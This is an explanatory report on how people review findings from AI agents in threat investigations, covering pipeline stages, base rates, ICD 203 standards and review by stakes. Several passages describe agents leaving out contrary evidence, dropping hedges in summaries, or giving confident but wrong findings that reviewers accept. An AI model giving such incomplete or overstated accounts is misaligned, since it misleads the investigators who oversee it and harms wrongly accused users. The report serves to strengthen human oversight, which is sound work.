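# Human review of AI-assisted threat investigations

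## How AI agents carry out threat investigations

A threat investigation is the work of finding out whether accounts or network activity belong to a harmful operation, what that operation did and who runs it. Companies that offer chatbots investigate customers who use them for fraud, hacking or propaganda. Social media platforms look for networks of fake accounts. Many large organisations also have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors the organisation's computers and investigates alerts from its detection software. All of these teams produce findings, which are written conclusions with supporting evidence. People then act on the findings, for example by banning an account or calling the police.

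Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of the searching and reading in threat investigations, but AI agents now do much of it. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as search and databases. A human reviewer still has to accept, change or reject the finding before anyone acts on it. The value of that review depends a good deal on which parts of the work the agents did first and what they discarded before the review.

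### The stages of an investigation

Teams divide the work differently, but five stages cover most of it: detect, triage, investigate, attribute and act. The invented case below shows who does what.

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with a million accounts. Twelve of the accounts belong to a small public relations firm hired to turn a coastal town against a planned bridge. The firm's staff ask the chatbot for short comments in English, each in the voice of a different local resident, and post them on social media under false names.

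To detect this, a person at the company first describes what the company forbids and what it tends to look like in practice, which in this case is one user writing political comments as many different people. An AI agent then checks all one million accounts against the description. The description can be loose, whereas older search tools needed an exact phrase or picture. The agent flags nine of the firm's twelve accounts, some other harmful ones, and about a thousand unrelated to any operation, including accounts belonging to novelists, drama teachers and a marketing class.

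Triage is the first sorting of those flags into cases to investigate and cases to close. The agent opens each account, reads a sample of its owner's requests, and either closes the case or passes it on with a reason and a score. A flagged novelist is a false positive, meaning a harmless case judged harmful, while the firm's three missed accounts are false negatives, meaning harmful cases judged harmless. The investigator reads the shortlist and picks what to pursue, but doesn't see the cases the agent closed.

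In the investigation itself, the agent pulls the original logs and messages and finds that the nine accounts log in from the same two internet addresses. It uses those addresses to find two of the three missed accounts. It then matches the comments to posts on social media and drafts a report. The investigator decides which leads deserve more time, opens the records the draft is based on, and considers more ordinary explanations, such as a genuine residents' group whose volunteers share an office.

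Attribution is a judgment about who is behind the activity, and it involves a series of increasingly specific claims. In the bridge case, these are that the eleven accounts have one operator, that the operator works in a certain country, that it is a particular firm, and that the firm has a particular client. The agent assembles indicators, which are observed features such as the language of the prompts or the hours of work, and proposes a name. The person has to decide which claims the evidence supports. Here it probably supports naming the firm but not the client, because a chatbot's logs may not show who paid.

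The company then bans the eleven accounts, leaves the twelfth open, warns the social media platform and perhaps publishes what it found. An agent can prepare the list of accounts and the notices, but a person approves them because a mistaken ban cuts off a harmless customer and a false public accusation is hard to take back.

Published cases resemble this one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a few users who asked ChatGPT for information about US persons and drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. They wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese characters, which are typical of the mainland rather than Hong Kong, and were mostly active during mainland office hours. OpenAI concluded that the accounts likely originated in China, and banned them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is worded just as carefully. Anthropic gave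 one espionage actor an internal label, GTG-20006, and called its attribution "consistent with public reporting" that links the actor to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. Western intelligence agencies attribute that group to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, according to Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026). Anthropic also warned that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation, because AI lets one person sustain campaigns that used to take a skilled team.

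### How OpenAI and Anthropic describe their own work

Ben Nimmo and Albert Zhang of OpenAI's investigations team described their routine at a public event, *Inside OpenAI's Investigation into Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Debates*, which OpenAI (2026) posted in June. The transcript mixes up its speakers, but the answer about detection is almost certainly Nimmo's, since the speaker mentions Zhang as a colleague. He said investigators used to need the exact text, image or meme to search for. A looser search, for anything resembling the Chinese network of fake accounts known as Spamouflage, would return something like 99% false positives. Now investigators give agents the "rough characteristics" of what they are looking for, and the agents find it. A second set of agents then removes the false positives from the results. He said detection had improved by "orders of magnitude".

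Another answer, apparently Zhang's, describes the same system from an investigator's point of view. The agents work through the data while he sleeps and flag networks that look high-risk or match the profile of a known type of threat actor. When he comes in, he has about five potential cases to review. He also had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, read Chinese-language sources about a technology company and write a background report on it in English. OpenAI suspected the company of involvement in an operation whose accounts produced comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI had made the operation public two weeks before the event, in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*.

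According to the two speakers, human investigators take over after the filtering. They have to consider whether a suspect is simply a person commenting on politics in their own country, and try to rule that out. Colleagues check the evidence, and investigators need internal approval before they act. Sometimes an investigator drops a case halfway through. The procedure is sensible as described, but neither speaker gave figures for how often colleagues overturn a case or how many real operations the second set of agents discards.

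Tobias Peyerl, OpenAI's head of strategic intelligence and analysis, described how these investigations work in the company's talk *Building the Future of AI* (2026). The cheapest methods run first because they have to cover everything. Classifier models label each item, embeddings turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and clustering groups the results. Stronger, more expensive reasoning models then score the results against a list of harms that the models often drafted themselves. Finally, a team of agents writes the report, with a director, agents for the forensic and external evidence, an editor and a verifier. A person takes "the final look". Peyerl would set the level of automation according to the stakes, so a case that goes to law enforcement probably needs a person, while work on fraud and scams can be much more automated.

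The verifier in that team is also an agent. By the time an investigator opens the draft, a classifier, a grader, and the agents that gathered and verified the evidence could each have left out or distorted information.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six stages: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Triage is not a separate stage. Attribution happens only "where the evidence allows", so an investigation can end in a ban without identifying who was responsible. Anthropic splits what the bridge case groups together as acting into banning the accounts, improving its classifiers and policies with what it learned, and telling governments and partners. The page describes investigators reviewing the activity and doesn't mention agents, though in March 2025 Anthropic had already described using models to process large volumes of conversations. One method was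 hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual conversations and then summarises the summaries.

Anthropic has disclosed more about a related task, defending its own network. *How Anthropic's cybersecurity team built a threat detection platform with Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a tool called CLUE, which has two parts. The first triages every incoming alert before an analyst sees it. It looks up context in internal messages, documents and code, labels the alert (false positive, true positive, malicious or expected behaviour) and adds a confidence score. The second part investigates, using one agent that directs others to run database queries in parallel and then combines their findings into a summary. The average investigation involves 25 tool calls. Analysts can open the full transcript to see what the model examined.

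### How much faster the work has become

The idea that AI makes threat investigations a hundred times faster is based on a product that does a narrower job. In a customer story, *Outtake's agents resolve cybersecurity attacks in hours with OpenAI*, OpenAI (2025) reported that the security firm Outtake had cut takedown times "from 60 days to just hours". A hundredfold gain from 60 days would mean takedowns in a little over 14 hours. Outtake's agents look for websites, apps and social media accounts that impersonate a client, and file the removal notices. The client supplies a list of its genuine sites and accounts, and checking whether a site or account belongs to the client is far easier than finding out who runs a propaganda network. The figure is also Outtake's own, and OpenAI, which supplies Outtake's models, published it without explaining how it was measured.

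The figure also measures elapsed time. If a case waits seven weeks in a contractor's queue and then takes someone an hour, the work still takes an hour after the queue is removed. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which presents an economic model of language models in SOCs, says that there is no standard way to measure analysts' effort on each task and that the industry's figures mostly record elapsed time. Effort and elapsed time can change by very different amounts. In OpenAI's story about another customer, Doppel, response times fell from hours to minutes, while analysts' workload fell by 80% and the number of threats the system could handle tripled.

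Nimmo used the phrase "orders of magnitude" to describe detection. For the rest of the work, he said more modestly that each investigator now has "a couple of extra investigators" on hand, because Codex can spend two hours on one analysis while the person works on another.

Other figures come closer to measuring a person's work. CLUE correlates records in three or four minutes, a task that used to take hours, but Anthropic put the overall saving at five to ten times compared with manual triage. Even this is probably generous, because it rests on an estimate that people would have needed 1,870 hours to do one month of the tool's queries. Anthropic says that CLUE runs far more queries per investigation than an analyst reasonably could, so the estimate includes hours that nobody would have worked. In phishing triage, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) found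 up to 6.5 times as many true positives per analyst minute.

The gains are smaller again for whole alert investigations. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), analysts with an AI tool finished simulated investigations 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurately than analysts without it. If "faster" means they took 45–61% less time, they worked roughly two to two and a half times as fast. The study randomly assigned its 148 participants, so its design is one of the better ones available. Dropzone AI, whose product it tested, supported the project, though IT Brief UK reported that the alliance's own analysts handled the data. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent fourteen months inside a university's SOC and built an AI companion for its analysts. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time per ticket, compared with how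 long the analysts remembered manual work taking.

No published study has measured how much AI speeds up a whole threat investigation, from the first signal through attribution to a ban. The closest studies cover work only until an analyst closes an alert, and they find that people work about twice as fast with AI.

It makes sense that the gains shrink as the measurement covers more of the job, because more of the measured time goes to work that agents don't speed up. *From Hype to ROI* assumes, from practitioners' experience rather than measurement, that triage takes 20% of the effort on an alert, analysis 50% and documentation 30%. With those shares, an agent that made analysis instantaneous would only double an analyst's output. The paper also assumes that a high-severity alert takes an hour, so a hundredfold reduction in effort would leave the analyst 36 seconds for everything, including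 checking. Checking can take up all the time saved, and Banstola and colleagues point out that a tool defeats its purpose if verifying its output takes longer than handling the ticket by hand.

### Base rates and false alarms

The amount of checking needed depends on the base rate, the share of examined cases that are harmful. This rate is low in SOCs. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a study of AI alert triage, starts from the observation that the vast majority of alerts are not threats that need action. Martin noted that Anthropic's September report gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse. The example uses invented numbers because the base rate for the AI companies isn't public.

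If the company with a million accounts has 100 harmful ones, including the bridge firm's twelve, the base rate is one in ten thousand. Its detection system is very good, catching 95% of harmful accounts and flagging only 0.1% of harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

Of roughly 1,095 flags, 95 are right, which is under 9%, even though most people would describe the system as 95% accurate or better. Harmless accounts outnumber harmful ones so heavily that even a tiny error rate among them produces far more wrong flags than right ones. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of harmful cases caught and *f* the share of harmless cases flagged, the share of flags that are right is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). With ten times as many harmful accounts and the same system, that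 share rises to about 49%.

This is why a second set of agents investigates the flagged accounts. How much they help depends on their own error rates. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate security incidents, gives some idea of what those might be. In that test, an agent caught 97.1% of real attacks and raised a false alarm on 85 of 319 harmless alerts, or about 27%. That is far worse than the 0.1% above, but the harmless alerts had already tripped a detector, and so looked more suspicious than the average account. About 84% of the agent's alarms were right, but 60% of the test cases were real attacks, a much larger share than among the 1,095 flags. With the same error rates, the agent would keep about 92 of the harmful accounts and 266 of the harmless ones, so only about one in four of the cases that reached the investigator would be right. Even that estimate assumes that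 the second agent's mistakes are independent of the first's, and a novelist who fooled one language model may well fool another.

A stricter second agent would leave fewer false positives on the shortlist, but it would also discard more real cases. Published figures tend to cover only the drop in false positives. After Anthropic introduced CLUE, false positives fell from about a third of alerts to 7%. The company says it is still building the means to measure how often CLUE wrongly closes a real threat, and it concedes that "accuracy is harder to quantify than speed".

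Filtering can also encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. An investigator reviewing a thousand raw flags, nine in ten of them wrong, has good reason to be suspicious, but one who gets five well-written cases each morning, most of them sound, will usually be right to agree and gets little practice disagreeing. The investigator also doesn't see the cases the agents discarded. At the university's SOC, analysts reused the AI companion's output in more than 90% of their closing reports. Banstola and colleagues attribute this to the output being easy to verify. They may be right, but the rate would have been the same if analysts had stopped checking.

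## What a written finding must contain before it can be checked

An investigator who gets five finished cases in a morning has time to check a finding only if the draft points to the evidence for it. If a draft describes eleven accounts as "sharing infrastructure" but doesn't point to any login records, the investigator has to either trust the claim or redo the work.

The best-known rules for avoiding this problem come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203 or ICD 203, sets out what written analysis has to show its reader. The directive doesn't cover purely law enforcement information and binds only those agencies, so a chatbot company doesn't have to follow it. But the agencies have long had the same difficulty the company has now. The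 people who act on a conclusion didn't do the work behind it and usually can't repeat it.

### Origins and current status

In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) trace ICD 203 to two failures. The agencies didn't foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, and their joint estimate of October 2002 wrongly said that Iraq was continuing its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 Congress passed a law that required standards for the quality of reasoning in intelligence reports. ODNI issued the first version of the directive in June 2007 and the current one in January 2015.

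Later changes to ICD 203 have been administrative. One amendment gave more independence to the ombuds, an official who hears analysts' complaints about biased or politicised work, and another requires annual training. The wording of the standards has not changed since 2015. According to ODNI, the director approved them again in June 2023. In July 2026, ODNI's list of directives still included ICD 203 and showed no replacement.

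### The standards

ICD 203 has five general standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, and based on all available sources of intelligence. It must also meet nine more detailed "tradecraft" standards, which require analysts to:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods
2. express and explain the uncertainty in their main judgments
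3. separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments
4. analyse alternative explanations
5. show why the analysis matters to its reader, and what it implies
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain how their judgments differ from earlier ones, or why they haven't changed
8. make accurate judgments
9. use visual information where it helps.

Under ICD 203's accuracy standard, analysts also must not avoid difficult judgments just to minimise the risk of being wrong, so an agent can't meet the standard by hedging everything.

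### Likelihood and confidence

Analysts who express a probability in words must choose from one of two sets of terms, each tied to the same percentages.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
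| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The ICD 203 probability scale excludes 0% and 100%, so it has no term for certainty. The directive discourages mixing its two sets of terms, and an analyst who mixes them must add a note that both sets express the same probabilities.

Likelihood is how probable a conclusion is, while confidence is how good the basis for that judgment is. Suppose one coin has come up heads about 500 times in a thousand tosses, and a stranger then offers a second coin. The best estimate for the next toss of either coin may be a roughly even chance of heads, but only the estimate for the first coin deserves high confidence. Under ICD 203, a confidence level and a likelihood can't appear in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. "We have high confidence that the firm is likely responsible" could easily make a reader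 think that the firm is almost certainly responsible.

The directive describes likelihood in terms of events and developments, but the scale works just as well for a claim about who runs an account. A reviewer needs both likelihood and confidence, because a conclusion with a low likelihood may be wrong, while low confidence is a reason to look for more records before anyone acts.

Putting a number on each claim also shows when a series of likely steps leads to an unlikely conclusion. In the invented bridge case, suppose there is a 90% chance that one organisation runs the eleven accounts. If one does, there is a 75% chance that it is the public relations firm, and if it is the firm, there is a 60% chance that the town's ferry company hired it. The chance that the firm runs the accounts is then 0.9 × 0.75, or about 68%, and the chance that it runs them for the ferry company is 0.9 × 0.75 ×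 0.6, or about 41%. On the ICD 203 scale, it is very likely that one organisation runs the accounts, likely that the firm does, and unlikely that the firm does so for the ferry company.

Even within the agencies, analysts may not use the scale much. In an article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalled that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. The former analyst finds the framework restrictive and cumbersome, and says analysts tend to write "likely" or "unlikely" without percentages. Both words are on the scale, so a reader can't tell whether the writer had its ranges in mind. For example, OpenAI concluded that the accounts posing as a Hong Kong consultancy "likely" originated in China. In an intelligence report, that would mean a probability of 55–80%, which leaves at least a one in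 five chance that the conclusion is wrong, but OpenAI doesn't have to use the word that way. Writers can avoid this ambiguity by printing the range beside the word.

### Citing records and AI tools

ICD 203 leaves citation details to ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. Analysts must cite a source whenever a specific judgment depends on it, and should cite the most original source that has the information in usable form. Each citation must identify the source precisely enough for a reader to find it. It must also briefly describe anything that affects the source's quality, such as its age or the possibility that someone planted it, unless the main text already does so. ICD 206 strongly encourages a summary of the sources as a whole, including which ones matter most and where they conflict. If a source, such as a web page, might change or disappear, the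 agency must keep a record of it, normally for at least a year.

For a chatbot company, the most original source is usually the raw log entry or user message, and an agent's summary of it doesn't qualify.

In December 2024 ODNI issued Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 (ICS 206-01), which includes rules for citing AI tools, both generative AI and models that classify data. The standard applies to publicly and commercially available information. It replaced a 2017 standard that wasn't public, Federal News Network reported. Pangea Research explains that ICS 206-01 treats an AI tool as a source, so an analyst has to give enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. Zubic's guide, *ICS 206–01*, lists these details as the tool's name, the model version and settings, the origin of the training data, and measures of performance, including precision (the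 share of the tool's positive results that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that it finds).

Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces the standard's example for generative AI. The example names an invented platform and gives the prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing and its history with citations from National Geographic. A reader learns what the analyst asked, but not whether the answer was right or whether the cited articles exist. The example also has only one prompt, whereas a tool such as Anthropic's CLUE runs many queries in each investigation. For an agent, the equivalent of the prompt is the full transcript, with every query and result.

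ICD 505, the agencies' general directive on AI (ODNI, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), has no separate standard for AI-written analysis. It requires agencies to design AI tools, where relevant, so that staff can comply with two older directives, ICD 203 and ICD 206, and it leaves analytic bias to ICD 203. An AI-written finding therefore has to meet the same standards as one a person wrote. Staff remain responsible and accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to challenge, reject or replace an AI tool's findings. Agencies must normally tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, and must keep outputs traceable to inputs as far as practicable.

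### A confident paragraph and its faults

Suppose the agent in the bridge case gives the investigator the following paragraph.

> Quillmere Communications is running eleven accounts for the town's ferry company as part of a coordinated campaign against the bridge. The accounts share infrastructure, keep office hours and use near-identical prompts. They have flooded social media with hundreds of fake comments from local residents. We assess with high confidence that this is very likely a paid influence operation.

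It reads well, and much of it may be true, but it does not meet the six tradecraft standards that matter most for AI-assisted work.

The paragraph doesn't cite a record for any of its claims, so it fails the standard on sources. "Share infrastructure" could mean that the accounts logged in from one office, or only that they used the same mobile network, which thousands of strangers also use. The finding has to identify the records and describe their weaknesses. An agent can fail this standard by citing another agent's summary instead of the log, or by giving a stray web page as much weight as the company's own records.

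The last sentence combines confidence and likelihood without giving a reason for either. Under the standard on uncertainty, the finding must state why its writers are unsure and what information they lack. Reviewers can't judge certainty from the tone, because a language model can write as fluently about a guess as about a logged fact. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

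The phrase "fake comments from local residents" mixes evidence with judgment. The company has a record of the comments, but calling them fake is a conclusion about the people who wrote them. A writer has to keep the two apart and explain what would follow if an important assumption were wrong. Layers of summary make this harder. One agent may note that the comments appear to come from a single office, and the next may shorten the note and drop the word "appear".

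The paragraph doesn't consider any alternatives, such as a genuine residents' group. If the agent is told to include alternatives, it will probably produce some, but they may be easy to dismiss. Structured techniques such as Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which scores each item of evidence against several explanations, can help prevent this.

Its argument is weak for much the same reason. Similar prompts and activity during office hours fit a residents' group nearly as well as a firm, so they do little to show which is responsible. A logical argument also has to include significant evidence against its conclusion. If one of the eleven users had also asked for help with a letter supporting the bridge, the reviewer would need to know, but an agent told to build a case might leave it out.

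The investigator also can't tell that the triage agent labelled nine of these accounts a probable residents' group ten days earlier. ICD 203 requires an explanation when a judgment changes. An agent that starts each task afresh may have no record of the earlier judgment, and two runs on the same records can reach different conclusions without anyone noticing.

### The same finding in checkable form

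A checkable version might begin with the conclusions.

> One organisation very likely (80–95%) runs the eleven accounts. Quillmere Communications likely (55–80%) runs them. The records do not show whether anyone is paying it. We have high confidence in the first judgment because we have complete login logs and the users' own messages. We have moderate confidence in the second because it depends on two records and Quillmere may share its office network.

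A table would then link each claim to its evidence and mark the agent's inferences.

| No. | Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eleven accounts logged in only from the same two internet addresses in March | Login log, lines 1–412 | In the record |
| 2 | Their users requested 640 comments in the voices of local residents, and each user wrote as at least 20 different people | Messages 1–640 | In the record; the agent did the counting |
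| 3 | 212 of the comments appeared word for word on social media | Saved posts 1–212 | In the record; the agent did the matching |
| 4 | Quillmere holds one of the two internet addresses | Registry entry, saved 2 April | In the record |
| 5 | One user pasted in a staff rota with Quillmere's name at the top | Message 713 | In the record |
| 6 | One organisation runs the accounts | Claims 1 and 2 | Agent's inference |
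| 7 | Quillmere is that organisation | Claims 4 and 5 | Agent's inference; assumes that no other group uses Quillmere's network |

The rest of the finding would cover alternatives, changes and the use of AI.

> The main alternative is a genuine residents' group whose volunteers share an office. This would explain the shared addresses, but not why each user wrote as at least 20 people. Evidence that such a group rents space from Quillmere would make it more likely. On 23 March the triage agent labelled nine of the accounts a probable residents' group. We changed that judgment because of message 713 and the registry entry, which the triage agent had not read. An AI agent searched the records and drafted this finding. The case file contains the agent's model, version and instructions, and the full transcript. No person has opened the records yet.

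The new version omits the claim about the ferry company because no record supports it. It is much longer, but probably quicker to check. The accusation against a named firm depends on message 713 and the registry entry, so the reviewer can open those first. If a freelancer copied the rota from Quillmere's website, claim 7 loses much of its support, but claim 6 is unaffected.

Reviewers can still miss errors with this format, because an agent can cite a real record that doesn't support the claim beside it, or leave evidence out of the table. The percentages are also estimates, since no one can calculate a range such as 80–95% from the logs. To test their accuracy, the company would have to follow up its findings and check whether, for example, between 55% and 80% of those labelled "likely" turned out to be right.

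### Whether reviewers agree on what is good enough

ODNI has a scale for rating reports against the tradecraft standards. According to Van Gelder, whose research group has studied the scale, a rater scores the report from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on most standards and adds comments. Two raters agree on an evaluation and a third checks it. The guidance runs to 26 pages, but raters still have to decide for themselves what counts as "properly" describing a source.

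Marcoci and colleagues, from the same research group, tested how consistently people apply the scale. They recruited 15 postgraduates and PhD holders, mostly from the humanities, who had marked essays before, and trained them for two hours. Each then rated the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The researchers left out the standard on changes from earlier judgments because the problems had no history. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. By a common convention, a value below 0.40 is poor, 0.60–0.74 is good and above 0.75 is excellent.

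| Raters whose scores are averaged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

One person's overall rating therefore poorly predicts what another person would conclude. Agreement is higher with three raters, but the estimate is uncertain, ranging from 0.42 to 0.80. Dropping the standard on visual information raised agreement among three raters to 0.76, nearly as much as doubling the number of raters.

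These raters were new to the scale, and the problems were simple and self-contained. Professionals might be more consistent, but real cases are harder, and Marcoci and colleagues don't claim to know which effect would be larger. They also averaged the raters' independent scores, whereas ODNI's raters discuss theirs.

Agreement doesn't make a rating right, either. In a separate study that van Gelder describes, ratings on the scale broadly matched the research group's own expert evaluations. That is encouraging, but it compares one set of opinions with another. Even the accuracy standard doesn't measure whether a conclusion is true. The scale grades judgments as unclear, conditioned or unconditioned, and Marcoci and colleagues gave unconditioned judgments the most points, so the agent's flat claim that Quillmere works for the ferry company might have scored well.

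Raters also complained of box-ticking, and one felt that the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". A tidy format is weaker evidence of careful work in a finding written by a language model than in one written by a person. A person who sorts evidence from assumptions usually has to think about which is which, but a model can produce the headings, probability words and table of claims in seconds, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

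Adding up scores lets a report with terrible logic do well overall, so van Gelder suggests setting a minimum for the essentials. A company could apply this by returning any finding that lacks a raw record for a major claim, however good the rest is. Van Gelder also points out that looking for specific faults may take much less work than confirming every virtue. Reviewers are probably also more likely to agree on a specific question, such as whether message 713 contains a staff rota, than on whether a finding describes its sources properly.

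It is uncertain whether following ICD 203 makes conclusions more accurate. Marcoci and colleagues cite critics who doubt it, and *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a journal editorial, summarises Mandel and Tetlock's argument that intelligence agencies should scientifically test their methods for improving analysts' judgment. The more modest case for applying the standards to AI-written findings is that they make errors easier to find if someone checks the findings.

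### The argument over reform

A report from Harvard's Belfer Center (2024) called for an update to ICD 203 to make clear who is accountable for analysis when AI is involved. Five months later, ICD 505 made staff accountable, but ODNI didn't change the standards in ICD 203.

An opinion piece that The Cipher Brief published in May 2026 argues more broadly that the standards suit a world of scarce, secret information and long written reports, whereas officials can now buy AI-generated analysis from private companies. It also warns that following the standards could become a bureaucratic performance. It proposes keeping the core principles but requiring analysts to document the data they gave the AI, their prompts and their reasons for choosing a model. Developers would build the standards into the tools, and dashboards would have to show uncertainty as written reports do. The piece says ICD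 505 makes a start on these changes.

*After the Intelligence Cycle*, also in The Cipher Brief, adds that a finished report usually leaves out the alternatives and source biases an analyst considered. AI tools could record these along the way. This may be the most useful proposal for a reviewer, since the record would show what an agent considered and discarded as well as what it concluded.

Defenders of ICD 203 don't necessarily object to AI. Russo, a commentator on intelligence, welcomes it where it strengthens sourcing, clarifies uncertainty and tests assumptions. But Russo worries that agencies will use AI to justify turning intelligence into a means of intervention and influence, which would undermine the requirement that analysis stay independent of policy. The May article doesn't propose this, so the two positions are closer than they seem.

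The remaining disagreement is about how much the rules should spell out. ICD 203 already requires analysts to describe their "methodologies", which could include prompts and models, but an analyst could do this in one line saying they used AI. ODNI has put more detailed rules in ICS 206-01, but those cover public and commercial information, not a company's private logs. The reformers are probably right that a reviewer needs more than one line.

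They are less convincing on alternative explanations. The May article predicts that AI will test competing hypotheses at scale, but the article in the CIA's journal warns that generative models create many "convincing-but-wrong" hypotheses. The reviewer has to check every plausible explanation that an agent adds to a finding.

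## Deciding which findings a person must check

Even a well-written finding takes time to check, and agents can produce more findings than a team can read. Suppose a team has 200 hours a week and spends 20 hours on each case, so it closes 10 cases a week. If agents hand it 1,000 finished cases a week and it reads them all, each case gets 12 minutes. In that time, an investigator could read the finding on the bridge accounts, but probably couldn't also open the login logs, look up who holds the internet address and rule out a residents' group.

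The team also has a problem if it refuses to rush, because human checking then limits how many cases it can finish. Suppose 2 of the 20 hours per case are human checking that nobody can shorten. Agents do the other 18 hours of work a hundred times faster, in about 11 minutes. A case now takes 2.18 hours instead of 20, so the whole job is only about 9 times faster. In general, if a share *h* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes *k* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*) times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Here *h* is one tenth, so the whole job can't become more than 10 times faster, however fast the agents get. A team that spent all 200 hours on checking would get through 100 cases a week and leave the other 900.

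### How stretched security teams are

Few security teams have hours to spare. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), an annual survey by the security training company SANS Institute, describes a typical security operations center (SOC) as having about 10 full-time staff and reports that 79% of SOCs run around the clock. Ten people each working 40 hours a week would put two or three on duty at a time in a SOC that runs around the clock.

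SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to spend 10 minutes on each alert. Ten analysts on eight-hour shifts would have about a minute per alert. The paper also reports that two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep pace and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. TandemTrace sponsored the paper, which uses the company's AI platform as its illustration, so the choice of figures may favour automation. But if the figures are even roughly right, the alternative to hurriedly checking an agent's work is often not investigating the alert at all.

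Many teams have adopted AI without deciding who checks it. Of the 444 practitioners in Crowley (2026), *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, 79% use AI or machine learning tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Crowley warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* reports on a separate SANS survey of 536 IT and security professionals, in which AI guidance had misdirected two-thirds at least once in the past year and 9% more than twenty times, not counting any errors they didn't notice.

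### Four ways to spend the hours

A team can check every finding briefly. This puts a person's name on every decision and works for questions that take a minute to answer. But a temporary restriction gets the same 12 minutes as an accusation against a government. A hurried reviewer will also tend to read the agent's summary and skip the records, where mistakes would show.

Another option is to check only the findings that an agent flags as doubtful. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 findings are wrong, and the agent flags 100, including 30 of the wrong ones. Reviewers then have two hours for each flagged case, but they miss the other 20 mistakes because they never open those cases. The method depends on how reliably the agent flags its own mistakes, and practitioners told SANS that confident but wrong output is among the main failures. Many teams go further and let the AI close cases it classifies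 as harmless, which creates other problems.

A random sample doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. If the team checks 100 of the 1,000 findings at random, it should find about 5 of the 50 mistakes and can estimate that roughly 5% of all findings are wrong. That estimate is useful, but it doesn't help the people affected by the other 45 or so mistakes.

The fourth option is to decide how much to check a finding by the action that would follow from it. Matt Bromiley, a SANS instructor, told Help Net Security that analysts should learn how a tool fails and verify "in proportion to what being wrong costs you". Peyerl of OpenAI similarly suggested setting the level of automation according to the stakes. Canada's rules for federal agencies take the same approach, requiring a human decision where an algorithm's likely impact is high, as Ben Green describes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring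 Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021).

The value of reviewing a finding is roughly *p* × *c* × *H*, where *p* is the chance that the finding is wrong, *c* is the chance that the reviewer notices the mistake, and *H* is the harm it would do. Suppose a wrongful restriction causes a user 5 hours of trouble and a wrongful referral to the police causes 500. If 20% of restrictions and 2% of referrals are wrong, and reviewers catch half the mistakes, reviewing a restriction saves half an hour on average, and reviewing a referral saves 5 hours. A referral therefore warrants ten times as much attention as a restriction, even though referrals are wrong less often.

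### Matching the check to the action

The grades below are judgments, and a company would have to adapt them to its own users.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the company undo it? | Would an appeal expose the mistake? | Review before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch an account | Low: some loss of privacy | Yes | No, because the user doesn't know | A person checks a random sample; watching ends on a set date |
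| Restrict some features | Low to moderate | Yes, quickly | Sometimes | One person opens the most important record |
| Ban one account | Moderate, or severe if the user's income depends on it | Partly | Often, if the user knows the reason | One person opens the records behind each major claim |
| Ban a network | The same for every user, plus a false link between strangers | Partly | Less often, because each user can answer only for one account | One person checks how each account connects to the rest; a second checks whether they are one operation |
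| Refer to the police | Severe: possible questioning, search or arrest | No | No, because the user may first hear of it from the police | Two people check the records separately, and a lawyer approves |
| Name a state publicly | Severe, and it affects many people | No, because a correction reaches fewer readers | No, because a state may deny the charge whether or not it is true | Two people check separately, a third argues for other explanations, and a senior manager approves |

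More harmful actions aren't always more likely to be appealed. Watching an account does little damage, but a mistake can continue for months because the user has no reason to complain. The table therefore lists a sample and an end date as requirements.

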